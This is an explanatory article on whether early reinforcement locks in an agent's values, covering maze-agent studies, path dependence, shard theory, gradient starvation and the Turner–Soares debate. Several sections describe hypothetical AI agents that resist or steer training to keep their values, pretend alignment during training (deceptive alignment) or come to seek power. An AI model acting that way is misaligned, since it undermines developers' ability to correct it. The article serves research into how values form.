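# Does early reinforcement fix an agent's values? Order and timing in training

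## Reinforcement, values and what it means for order to matter

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Developers often train in stages, with different tasks and rewards in each. Researchers still disagree about how much the order of these stages determines which goals the agent ends up with, and about whether a goal acquired early can persist through later training.

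Suppose two copies of an agent learn to walk through small mazes. One copy trains first in mazes that contain a red diamond, then in mazes that contain a red cross, and gets a reward each time it reaches the object. The other copy trains with the cross first and the diamond second, so both get the same rewards for the same two kinds of object. If each copy is then placed in a new maze with a blue cross in one corner and a red ring in another, do they head for the same object?

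Early reinforcement does not necessarily fix an agent's values. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents on two goals in sequence and 12 on a single goal, using twelve objects in three colours and four shapes. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, and each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then offered every agent 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. When the two goals shared a feature, as a red diamond and a red cross do, swapping the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The cross shape often had much less influence on those preferences if the cross came second, likely because an agent already drawn to red things reaches red crosses without having to learn anything about crosses. When the goals had nothing in common,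 Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

Still, the order of training had only a small effect on the agents' choices. Brown and Young also built simple models that predict an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on, and compared their average error on two-stage agents (a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction). Uniform guessing scored 0.378, and a model that used only the last stage scored 0.264. A model that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.202, and one that also used the order scored 0.185. So early training did affect the agents' choices, but most of that effect did not depend on its coming first. Each agent had only one random seed, in one kind of maze, so the exact ratios should not be given much weight.

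### How reward changes an agent

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its situation into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

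Policy-gradient methods approach that aim in small steps. The agent acts for a while, and then the learning rule changes the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action $a_t$ more likely. $A$, the advantage, measures how much better that action is than the policy's average from the same situation. Better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less likely. A reinforcement event is a reward together with the update that strengthens the computations credited with it. The formula has no term for why the agent took an action. If the agent reached a red cross because part of its network responds to red, the update strengthens that part, whether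 or not the designer meant to reward reaching crosses.

The expectation in the formula runs over actions that the current policy takes, so the agent learns from experience that its own present behaviour produces. This is called on-policy learning. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on the simplest such method, explains that the policy usually becomes less random during training because the update pushes it towards rewards it has already found. The policy may get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves it although a better policy exists. The plainest reason to expect order to matter is that once an agent stops trying an action, it collects no reward for it, so training doesn't reinforce that action. Shard theory, an account of how agents acquire motives, builds on this feedback loop.

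Other algorithms rely less on the agent's current behaviour for training because they store past experience in a replay buffer. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe the usual arrangement, in which the buffer collects transitions (a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed) as the agent acts, and drops older ones as new ones arrive. The network trains on small random samples from the buffer. The agent therefore learns partly from what an earlier version of itself did, and it may train on the same early experience many times.

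### The stages of a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, if it is used at all. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with published data and training recipes, describes a typical sequence. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Midtraining continues in the same way on 100 billion selected tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and some instructions and worked reasoning. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents.

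Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to train it to favour the preferred one in each pair. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass a check, such as a correct result in mathematics. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

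Only that last stage has the on-policy loop. During pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed in advance, so the model's predictions don't affect which document comes next. An experiment that reorders pretraining data therefore tests whether order matters without the loop. This is a different question from the one about the maze agents, though both are described in the same terms.

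### What counts as a value

A value here is a learned influence on decisions that steers the agent towards some kind of outcome across many situations. The maze agents show why the definition refers to what the agent pursues. Brown and Young trained one agent only on red crosses and another only on red diamonds, so colour and shape were equally good guides to the reward in both cases. Given a choice afterwards, the first agent strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the second strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. The reward had the same form in both mazes, so nobody could have inferred these different values from the reward alone.

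Skill is also separate from values. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes acting capably in a new situation from using that capability for the goal the designer intended. An agent can act capably but pursue a different goal when both goals called for similar behaviour throughout training, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. An agent that navigates every new maze efficiently to the wrong object has lost none of its skill. A clumsy agent that bumps into walls but keeps setting off towards the red cross still has the value.

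In reinforcement learning, a "value function" gives the total future reward expected from a given situation under a given policy. This differs from an agent's values, because an agent may accurately predict the reward from outcomes that its behaviour doesn't favour outside the training tasks.

To detect values, Brown and Young offered agents choices that training had never covered and checked whether their answers were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing object $a$ over object $b$ as $\sigma(v_a - v_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Scores fitted to three quarters of the choices predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs that were clear-cut. The reward did not require this consistency, so it is fair evidence that something steers the agent across situations.

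Evidence from language models is usually weaker. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and made six copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All six then had the same fine-tuning and preference training. The copy that finished pretraining on text about safety kept more of its refusals of harmful requests through preference training than the copy that finished on ordinary web text. But it also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The lasting effect looks more like a readiness to refuse than a concern about harm, and only a concern about harm would be a value in the full sense.

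### Lock-in and its look-alikes

Lock-in is the strong claim that a value formed early in training persists even when later training of ordinary strength favours another. "Ordinary strength" means about the amount of data and the size of updates in a normal training stage, since unlimited effort could presumably retrain any value. Researchers do not always distinguish lock-in from several weaker findings that resemble it.

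Brown and Young report that values persist across stages. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds at the end, far more than an agent trained on the cross alone, and the same pattern held across their two-stage agents. However, the runs behind this comparison had only one object in each maze, so the agent never met a blue diamond during the second stage. Its preference for them persisted because it never led to wasted steps, so the updates had no occasion to weaken it. A test of lock-in would also put blue diamonds in the second-stage mazes, where each step towards one would incur a penalty of 0.1. Brown and Young did train other agents with a distracting object in view, but they left those runs out of the comparison.

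A value may also survive because the network has become less able to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This would preserve good values, bad values and mistakes alike. Researchers can test for it by checking whether the agent still learns other things. Sample training curves from the maze agents often show performance falling when the goal changed and then recovering quickly, so those networks could still learn. Lu and colleagues provide a clearer test. They trained two of their copies by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors, and both reached nearly the same accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%. Over the same training, the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy. A general failure to learn cannot explain this gap, because both copies learned the task almost equally well.

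Early training can also leave traces that no longer show in behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights on two sets of handwritten digits, in opposite orders, and then gave both networks the same long final stage on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the internal representations still differed. On a scale where 0 means that two layers of the networks encode the images alike, the matched pairs averaged 0.139, and five pairs that continued for 50,000 updates were at 0.190. The matched networks also still disagreed on about 3% of individual images, so their behaviour had not converged completely. Language models retain similar traces. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), simple classifiers applied to a language model's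 internal activations could distinguish material used in the first of six fine-tuning stages from material used in the last, with about 85% accuracy in one set-up. When the model had trained on all six sets mixed together, the classifiers did no better than chance.

Neither result shows that an early value still controls behavior, because a network can retain a trace of its training history that doesn't affect its decisions. But such a trace may begin to affect them later. Lu and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning, their web-text and safety-text copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. The difference between them appeared only during the next round of training.

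### Path dependence: two extremes and three diagrams

Lock-in is one form of path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger's 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process and training dynamics. An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to arrive at one solution when several fit the data. In a talk the same year, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger had described both a high and a low path-dependence world because, he argued, researchers understood these biases too poorly to rely on a single account.

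If order matters as much as it possibly can, what a network learns early strongly shapes the outcome, and small details of the training procedure change what it learns early. Training never completely deletes an early circuit (a group of connected units that performs part of the task), and the final model still uses it for whatever part of the task it first solved. High-level properties stay roughly constant through the late phases, so inspecting the model halfway through training reveals a lot about the finished model, even if the model becomes much more capable. To judge which of two final models is more likely, one has to reason through the order in which the network learned things, not just compare how simple the two models are.

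In the minimum case, the order of learning makes no difference and training runs produce similar models. Powerful new circuits replace clumsy older ones, and a model's high-level properties often change drastically near the end of training. Because chance events during training don't affect the outcome, a developer might arrange training so that it nearly always favours the solution with the smallest circuit, for example.

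Hebbar and Hubinger draw three diagrams of how training might run. In one, a network ends up in the same place whether it learns feature A or feature B first, so speeding up A doesn't change the final model. In another, the network can reach two end states. Feature A makes it easier to learn C, B makes it easier to learn D, and C and D exclude each other, so an early push towards A or B decides the result. A route may exist between the two end states, but training stops before the network follows it. Suppose that C goes with corrigibility (accepting correction from its developers) and D with deceptive alignment (behaving well in training to serve some other aim). Then a developer who finds C or D late in training can trust that the final model will have it too. In the third diagram, the network also seems to have settled into C or D, but a component E arises at the last moment and destroys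 both, along with any safety that depended on C.

The first and third diagrams both have low path dependence, but an observer who stopped watching early would mistake the third for the second. This is a problem for values, because evidence that a value has lasted until now does not show whether an E is still to come.

One proposed mechanism for high path dependence is that a task can be divided into concepts in several different ways, each stable once learned. Another is that early features can reduce the gradients needed to learn alternatives. Once a feature handles part of the task, little error remains there for the learning rule to correct. This seems to have happened with the maze agents, which already reached red crosses by favoring red and so developed only a weak preference for crosses. The last mechanism involves features that need several steps in a row, none of them useful alone.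 Training has difficulty finding these features, so whether a network ever learns one may depend on which pieces it happens to have.

Transitions like grokking suggest that order may matter less. In grokking, a network that seemed to have finished learning abruptly switches to a more general solution and loses its early circuits. Hebbar and Hubinger add that a task may overdetermine the correct ontology, so that every run learns to divide the task into the same concepts. There may also be many low-loss paths between solutions. A network with millions of parameters can perhaps move between two very different-looking solutions without performing worse along the way, so it would not be trapped in either.

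They stayed mostly agnostic about which world is real. They also grouped the properties together on what they called a hunch that the properties correlate. The hunch matters for values because a process could have one property and lack another. For example, final models might vary a great deal from run to run even if each run's early values don't last.

In the discussion under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk objected that some training processes depend heavily on their path and others do not, so he thought it more precise to ask about a given process than about training in general. He added that low path dependence is hard to establish, since one would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically every input. Hubinger agreed and called the variation between processes an important point of intervention, because a developer might choose a process based on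 how path-dependent it is.

Other replies support him. Neel Nanda pointed to induction heads, components that help a language model continue patterns it has seen earlier in a text. They form suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures, which is evidence against path dependence for that component. Another commenter described a small network trained on toy data with a penalty on large weights for only the first 100 or so steps. The brief penalty changed the network's final decision boundary, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. His opponent accepted that a deliberate push could do this but declined to call it path dependence, since the path would hardly matter under the ordinary randomness of training. Their disagreement was about the definition of path dependence. The deliberate push is the relevant case for anyone who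 chooses the order of an agent's rewards.

In a further reply, a commenter predicted that safety-relevant path dependence would come mostly from a model's behaviour influencing its own training data. The commenter expected such influence by default in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary next-word training. If that is right, no single answer will cover both a maze agent and the pretraining of a language model, and a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

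### Three tests

Researchers can test these claims quantitatively by swapping the order of training, predicting the final model from an earlier checkpoint, or trying to reverse a value learned early.

An order-swap test trains two copies of a model on the same material in different orders and compares the results. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), a study of instruction tuning, is a good example of a carefully controlled test. The two runs in each pair used the same examples, number of steps and random seed, and differed only in the order of two blocks. With three seeds per order, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was about two percentage points. The study rightly treats any result whose interval includes zero as unresolved, because finding no effect in a small test does not show that order is irrelevant.

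Recency is the larger confound. Networks tend to forget old tasks while they train on new ones, so a copy that finishes on B will differ from a copy that finishes on A even if early training has no special lasting effect. Mutlu's shared final stage addresses this by comparing A, B, C with B, A, C. Even then, a surviving difference may favour the later material. Lu and colleagues trained one copy on filtered web text and then safety text, trained another in the reverse order, and put both through identical fine-tuning and preference training. On three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the copy that had safety text last. It fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the copy that had safety text first, much as it did in copies that had only web text at that stage. This is path dependence, but it runs against lock-in because the later text had the more lasting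 effect.

The checkpoint test measures how well a partly trained model predicts the finished one. It needs saved intermediate versions, which the *Olmo 3* developers and a few others release. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) applies the test to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user's opinion. It records which questions each released model gives way on, then measures how much earlier checkpoints improve a prediction of that pattern based on the model's answers without pressure. Models with the same base but different post-training gave way on different questions, so the base alone did not determine the pattern. As a necessary control, the study also tests predictions from unrelated models. If every run ends in the same place, any checkpoint predicts any final model, and successful prediction is not evidence that early values persisted. Good prediction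 may also mean only that later training never acted on the property.

Only a reversal test measures lock-in directly. In this test, an agent that has formed one value is trained towards a competing one, then compared with a fresh agent that gets only the second training. If the old value keeps prevailing where the two conflict, while the agent still learns other things normally, lock-in is the natural explanation. If the old value gives way after somewhat more training than the fresh agent needed, it had inertia but was not locked in. The refusal experiments fall short of this test because neither the preference training nor the arithmetic was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the refusals wore away as a side effect.

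A result should also state how strong the later training was, because surviving a very small later stage is weak evidence that a value lasts. Brown and Young's two stages were equally long, whereas *Olmo 3*'s midtraining was less than 2% the size of its pretraining. Relative size evidently matters. Lu and colleagues inserted the same 500 million tokens at successively later points in pretraining, where they equaled about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the preceding training. The refusal advantage of safety text over web text shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0 and then to about 0.5.

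## The shard theory claim that existing motives steer later reinforcement

Shard theory offers a reason to think that an early value could survive a reversal test. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), credits the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They proposed that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up and that are each active only in certain contexts. For instance, if a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward system, the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, grow stronger and more general, and the person comes to care about friendship. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

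A shard can be much narrower than a value. A baby's habit of grabbing any lollipop in view is a simple shard, and it becomes a value only if it later steers the child towards lollipops in many situations.

None of this yet implies that early values last. The argument for that conclusion has five premises, which come from Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) and from a story by Turner about an agent that seeks diamonds:

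1. Reward strengthens the computations that are active when it arrives.
2. Those computations shape the agent's actions, and so what it experiences next.
3. Later rewards therefore credit the motives that led the agent to them.
4. A motive that already earns the reward leaves little error from which a rival could grow.
5. An agent that understands its training may avoid experiences that would change its values.

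### The baby and the lollipop

Udell starts with a newborn. Genes fix the reward circuits deep in the baby's brain, but his neocortex starts out random, so his first actions are mostly random too. Eventually he gets a lollipop into his mouth, and the sugar activates the reward circuits. A crude rule then strengthens some of the computations that came before the reward. Udell guesses that it might strengthen everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before then. One of the strengthened computations responds to a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field. The next time the baby sees a red lollipop, he is more likely to reach for it, which brings more sugar and strengthens the same computation again. If crying happens to bring a lollipop into view, the rule strengthens the crying as well, and the two habits form a chain.

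For artificial agents, the premise that reward strengthens active computations is hardly disputed, since it roughly describes the policy-gradient update. But we can't tell from it which value will form. Such a crude rule strengthens many computations at once, including those behind random twitches. Udell expects the twitches to stay minor because they don't reliably lead to reward, while every proxy that gets even slightly more reinforcement keeps some influence. The baby might end up drawn to red discs, to sweetness and to the adult who brings the lollipops. So early reward produces many candidate values, and later experience strongly affects which of them grow.

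Udell also admits that shard theory has no good explanation for why people seem to get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any punishment. Reward circuits that respond only to simple sensations should not be able to use this better understanding. If people do change this way, an early motive can weaken without any reinforcement against it.

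The premise that actions shape later experience is true by definition in on-policy learning and false when a model trains on fixed text. Udell makes the same distinction, though he thinks the theory may still have implications for models trained on fixed data. In on-policy learning, the strength of the effect depends on how much choice the agent has. A baby who cries for lollipops may get more of them, but his parents still decide most of what he eats. Likewise, a developer who designs the mazes decides most of what a maze agent will encounter. A small mathematical model of an agent that learns from its own choices can quantify this dependence.

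### Turner's diamond-seeking agent

Turner told his story in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He asked whether developers could train an AI to care about diamonds while it is stupid and have it still care about them once it is smart. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and he counted the story as a success if the AI makes lots of diamonds, however badly it treats people. He warned that he was making up many of the details and that many would turn out to be wrong.

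The agent begins as a network that has learned about the world from large amounts of data, so it presumably has a concept of a diamond. It has also learned to move by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for going near a diamond. This could easily teach it to approach gems, shiny things or objects of any kind. In Turner's story the developers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or some other shiny white object, and penalise the agent for approaching the replacement. He expects these corrections to work because the agent doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it can't pretend to have the intended motive in order to protect a different one.

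The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving difficult mazes in the real world. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Suppose the agent explores a new maze and sees a diamond at the end. Its existing attraction to diamonds leads it to take the last few steps, and the reward strengthens that attraction along with whatever got the agent through the maze. Turner argues that the attraction to diamonds gains the most across all the tasks, because every reward involves a diamond and only some involve a maze or a chessboard.

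Timing also matters because an agent can't easily form a motive around something it has no concept of. Turner thinks the agent will become attracted to diamonds before it learns how its training works, so he expects it to care about reward itself, but only weakly. He described this view as tentative.

The premise that later rewards reinforce existing motives is plausible where those motives led to the reward, but the same process also strengthens new ones. By the end of the story the agent also seeks power, because doing so helped with a wide range of tasks, and it values games, reward and human approval, though less strongly. The story also doesn't test whether the early value is locked in, because the developers placed diamonds at every reward. If the later mazes had rewarded reaching rubies and penalised steps towards diamonds, the updates would have weakened the agent's attraction to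 diamonds.

### Gradient starvation

As the agent becomes more capable, it develops advanced concepts that people might find alien. Turner argues that these wouldn't replace the diamond concept in the agent's decisions, because the diamond concept already brings in the reward. It therefore "gradient starves" its potential replacements and has what he called "job security".

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for a case where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer features that are just as informative. They analysed a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Every input in the first class contains a feature $x_1$, and a fraction $\lambda$ also contain a second feature, $x_2$. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the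 first class.

Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly the network has learned to respond to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $z$ be the weight that carries both responses to the output. During training, $\beta$ grows at the rate

$$\beta' = \frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}$$

As $\alpha$ rises, the denominator grows and $\beta$ slows down. The network can already classify inputs that contain both features by using $x_1$, so those inputs leave little error from which to learn $x_2$. Meanwhile $\alpha$ also grows from the inputs that contain $x_1$ alone. Suppose training stops as soon as the network gives every input in the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of belonging to it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that its confidence on an input containing only $x_2$ is then at most

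$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}}$$

If a tenth of the inputs contain $x_2$ and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the limit is about 72%, even though $x_2$ is perfect evidence. The proof depends on strong assumptions, such as cleanly separated classes and a common feature that starts with a lead over the rare one. An appendix relaxes some of these assumptions.

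To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a standard set of images, then trained an ordinary deep network to tell the animals apart. It classified all the altered test images correctly but got only 43.2% of the untouched images right, worse than guessing. The training pictures also showed whiskers and body shapes, but the network had relied on brightness.

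Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a more general theory. In their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified, linearised network when two features of unequal strength are coupled. They compared the effect to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no more mistakes on the book, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess.

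A fairly small change to training can reduce the effect. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which holds back the dominant feature and lets others develop. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where colour usually matched the correct label during training and usually contradicted it in the test. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. Label noise capped the best possible score at 75%. The second network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the shapes and mostly relied on them. If motives behave like features, a developer could perhaps let a rival motive grow without first removing the old one.

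These studies give Turner limited support, because both concern classifiers with fixed labels and neither varied the order of training. Brightness won because it was conspicuous and present in every picture, not because the network encountered it first. In the linearised theory of 2020, order cannot affect the final result, because the loss has a single lowest point. A network that trains to the end on the same data reaches that point whatever the order, and the stronger feature starves the weaker one even if the weaker one had a head start. This kind of starvation is therefore compatible with low path dependence. An early lead would matter only if something else happened, such as training stopping before the rival feature caught up.

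In reinforcement learning, the advantage plays a similar role to the classifier's error. An agent that collects the full reward every time does no better than its own average, so the advantage is near zero and the updates strengthen almost nothing. This protects the old motive only while it keeps earning the reward. Once the reward moves from diamonds to rubies, walking to diamonds no longer earns it, and the updates can start strengthening a competing motive as soon as the agent happens to reach a ruby. Gradient starvation could therefore explain the maze agents' weak preference for crosses, but not why a value would persist through training that works against it.

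### Protecting one's own values

An agent that knows its experiences will change it could try to choose them with that in mind. Udell gives the example of a person with an offer from a top law school that leads to a career in big corporate firms. The pay would serve many of his goals, but he dislikes his own egotistical streak and expects the school to keep rewarding it. He turns the offer down while his other values still outweigh that streak. Udell says people avoid heroin for the same reason. They know it would be intensely rewarding, but they foresee that afterwards they would care less about everything else.

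Udell thinks avoiding addiction makes no sense if trained agents simply aim at reward. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because someone who wanted only pleasure but planned decades ahead would also have good reason to avoid addiction. He also mentions people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully staying away from the bar. Their other values protect them only until the sight of a drink triggers the old urge.

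A value may also resist change without much planning. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, the LessWrong user peligrietzer describes trying ketamine before studying mathematics. He says the experience directly reinforced taking it but left him disposed against taking it again, because he also learned that the habit had implications that conflicted with a motive he already had. He concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely without its values drifting far, since reinforcement is gradual and one trial rarely does much. This is a single case of introspection, and nobody can check what his brain reinforced. But it shows a gap in the argument, because strengthening a computation need not make the agent more likely to act on it if the same experience teaches the agent that doing so conflicts with a stronger motive.

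In Turner's story, the agent eventually understands how training changes it. If it still mainly wants diamonds at that point, it foresees that losing this motive would lead to fewer diamonds, so it prefers plans that preserve the motive. This is the part of the argument that could produce full lock-in, because the agent would resist training that favours something else. It also changes what "early" means, because the values that matter are the agent's main values when it comes to understand its training, which might be long after the first rewards.

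The premise is demanding because the agent has to predict how an experience would change its values, care about the result and have some influence over which experiences it gets. The law student could decline the offer, but developers normally choose an AI's tasks and apply the updates themselves, so the AI can affect its training only through its behaviour.

### Do large networks keep their early motives?

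In the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a commenter pointed out that Turner repeatedly relies on path dependence, whose exact nature is very unclear. His account requires gradient descent to elaborate the shards that already succeed. But a single step of gradient descent strengthens every input to a neuron that would have helped produce the desired result, so it is unclear why it would strengthen the diamond shard in particular.

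The commenter expected path dependence to be large in small networks and to vanish as networks grow. In a very large network, each update changes the parameters only slightly, so the network stays in a region where the loss is close to linear and the order of the updates makes little difference. On this view, large networks generalise well because they promote all the relevant hypotheses at once rather than just the first one that works. The commenter's one major reservation was that developers usually train larger networks on more data, so the total amount of path dependence might stay the same.

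The comment also suggests, in Turner's favour, that successful parts of a network might take over pieces of unsuccessful ones early in training, leaving the unsuccessful parts with less material from which to recover. A successful part with more connections can influence more of the network, so a small lead would compound. The comment offers no experiment for either picture. The refusal experiments by Lu and colleagues are some evidence that order still matters at a billion parameters, though they don't favour early training.

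The commenter was most bothered that the conclusion seemed too good to be true, because the ways gradient descent departs from ideal reasoning would have to be exactly the ones that alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the plan to fail, and that effective learning algorithms may well have properties that people want, especially if some humans have those properties because of how they learn. His reply is fair, but it leaves open whether gradient descent builds on existing motives at all, which an experiment could settle.

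### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Turner within days in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He argued that rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds produces "an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds". To get anything smarter, developers have to set tasks that require thought. The rewards for those tasks promote internal goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. A simple motive from the first stage would be only one of many by the time the agent was highly capable.

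He also doubted that the early training would produce the right motive. The developers wanted the agent to care that diamonds exist, but it might come to care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this a primary way he expected the story to go wrong. But he questioned why these other goals would replace an attachment to diamonds, since the agent might have both.

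Soares worried most about what happens when a capable agent reflects on its conflicting motives. He gave the example of a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After some thought, the person may side with the unease, even though the enjoyment is stronger. Similarly, a motive that dominated the agent's behaviour throughout early training might lose out once the agent decides what it really wants.

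Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would not adopt new goals that lead to fewer diamonds. He thought reflection mostly removes motives that directly conflict with other powerful ones, as the mockery does with kindness. If two motives only compete for resources, such as making diamonds and making staples, the agent could divide the resources between them. He still called Soares's point "a live and legit worry".

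His reply works only if the attachment to diamonds is still strong when the agent begins to reflect, and Soares's argument about harder tasks is a reason to doubt that. Others in the discussion noted that the outcome may depend on which motives are active during reflection. One argued that an interest in science or in gaining power would have an advantage because such motives are part of the planning process that carries out the reflection, whereas a craving for ice cream is something a person plans around. Another replied that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could reward the agent, while it reflects, for reaching conclusions that favour diamonds. This commenter thought the remaining question was how active a motive trained in mazes would be at such moments. If it is hardly active, early training on simple tasks does little to determine what the capable agent wants.

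Soares and Turner were partly arguing about different goals. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares later complained that people answer the diamond problem with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He wanted to know how to build an AI that cleanly pursues one objective. Turner had said from the start that he wasn't trying to build a pure diamond maximiser, which he considered extremely hard and unnatural. An early value could persist in Turner's sense without becoming the agent's only value, which would leave Soares's problem unsolved.

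### The proponents' own doubts

Udell wrote that none of the experimental work had been done yet and that shard theory would probably not succeed. He thought it worth pursuing because the rival accounts also had little support. One holds that an agent adopts a single, more or less random proxy for the reward, and another holds that it always aims at reinforcement itself.

Turner's open questions included whether the shard theory picture is even broadly right. He had seen "weak-moderate" evidence for it in videos of trained agents. He thought researchers could soon check whether the diamond concept and the diamond shard form as he described, because both should form early in training and in systems much weaker than the one in his story. He cited in support a finding that image classifiers with different architectures learn the same examples in a similar order, which suggests that a small model's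 early training may resemble a large one's.

He was less sure how to show that the diamond shard would prevent other shards from removing it, and thought this would need a better theory of how values form. A sudden change in the agent's understanding might also undo the value. For example, if an AI that believed it was a robot discovers that it runs on a large set of servers, it might not know what now counts as being "near" a diamond.

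Shard theory's proponents themselves present it as conjecture that an early motive receives most of the later credit, that this leaves too little for competing motives, and that the agent eventually protects the early motive. Only the claims that reward strengthens active computations and that actions shape later experience follow from how on-policy learning works. Researchers have since begun to test shard theory's predictions on trained agents.

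## A worked model of an agent that learns from its own choices

According to shard theory, an agent's motives steer it towards the experiences that reinforce them. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how large a head start this gives an early motive, and when that head start becomes permanent. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, A (walking to a diamond) and B (walking to a ruby), and each reward makes the chosen option more likely next time.

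### An urn with a head start

A Pólya urn is about the simplest agent of this kind. It starts with one ball for option A and one for option B. At each step, we draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same colour. The draw stands for the agent's choice and the extra ball for the reward, which is the same for both options.

If the urn holds $N$ balls and a share $x$ of them are A, the next draw adds an A ball with probability $x$. The expected share afterwards is

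$$\frac{Nx + x}{N+1} = x$$

so on average the share stays where it is. Single urns do drift before they settle, and from one ball of each colour every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose a developer forces the first ten choices to be A. The urn then holds 11 A balls out of 12, and its expected long-run share of A is 11/12, or about 0.92. One such urn in 2,048 ends up with more B balls than A balls. If the developer instead lets the urn run freely for 1,000 draws before forcing ten choices of A, the urn then holds on average 511 A balls out of 1,012, a share of about 0.505.

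Part of this difference is built into the urn. Each new ball moves the share $1/(N+1)$ of the way towards the chosen option, which is a third of the way for the first ball and about a thousandth after 1,000 draws. Lowering the learning rate during training has a similar effect.

In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (2004), Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès studied a rule that also allows a constant step. Each rewarded choice moves the agent a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards always making that choice. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and equal rewards, ten forced A rewards raise the expected share of A from 0.5 to 0.70, whether they come at the start or after 1,000 free choices. Even so, every run eventually settles permanently on one option. An agent can therefore be prone to lock-in even if it gives early rewards no special weight.

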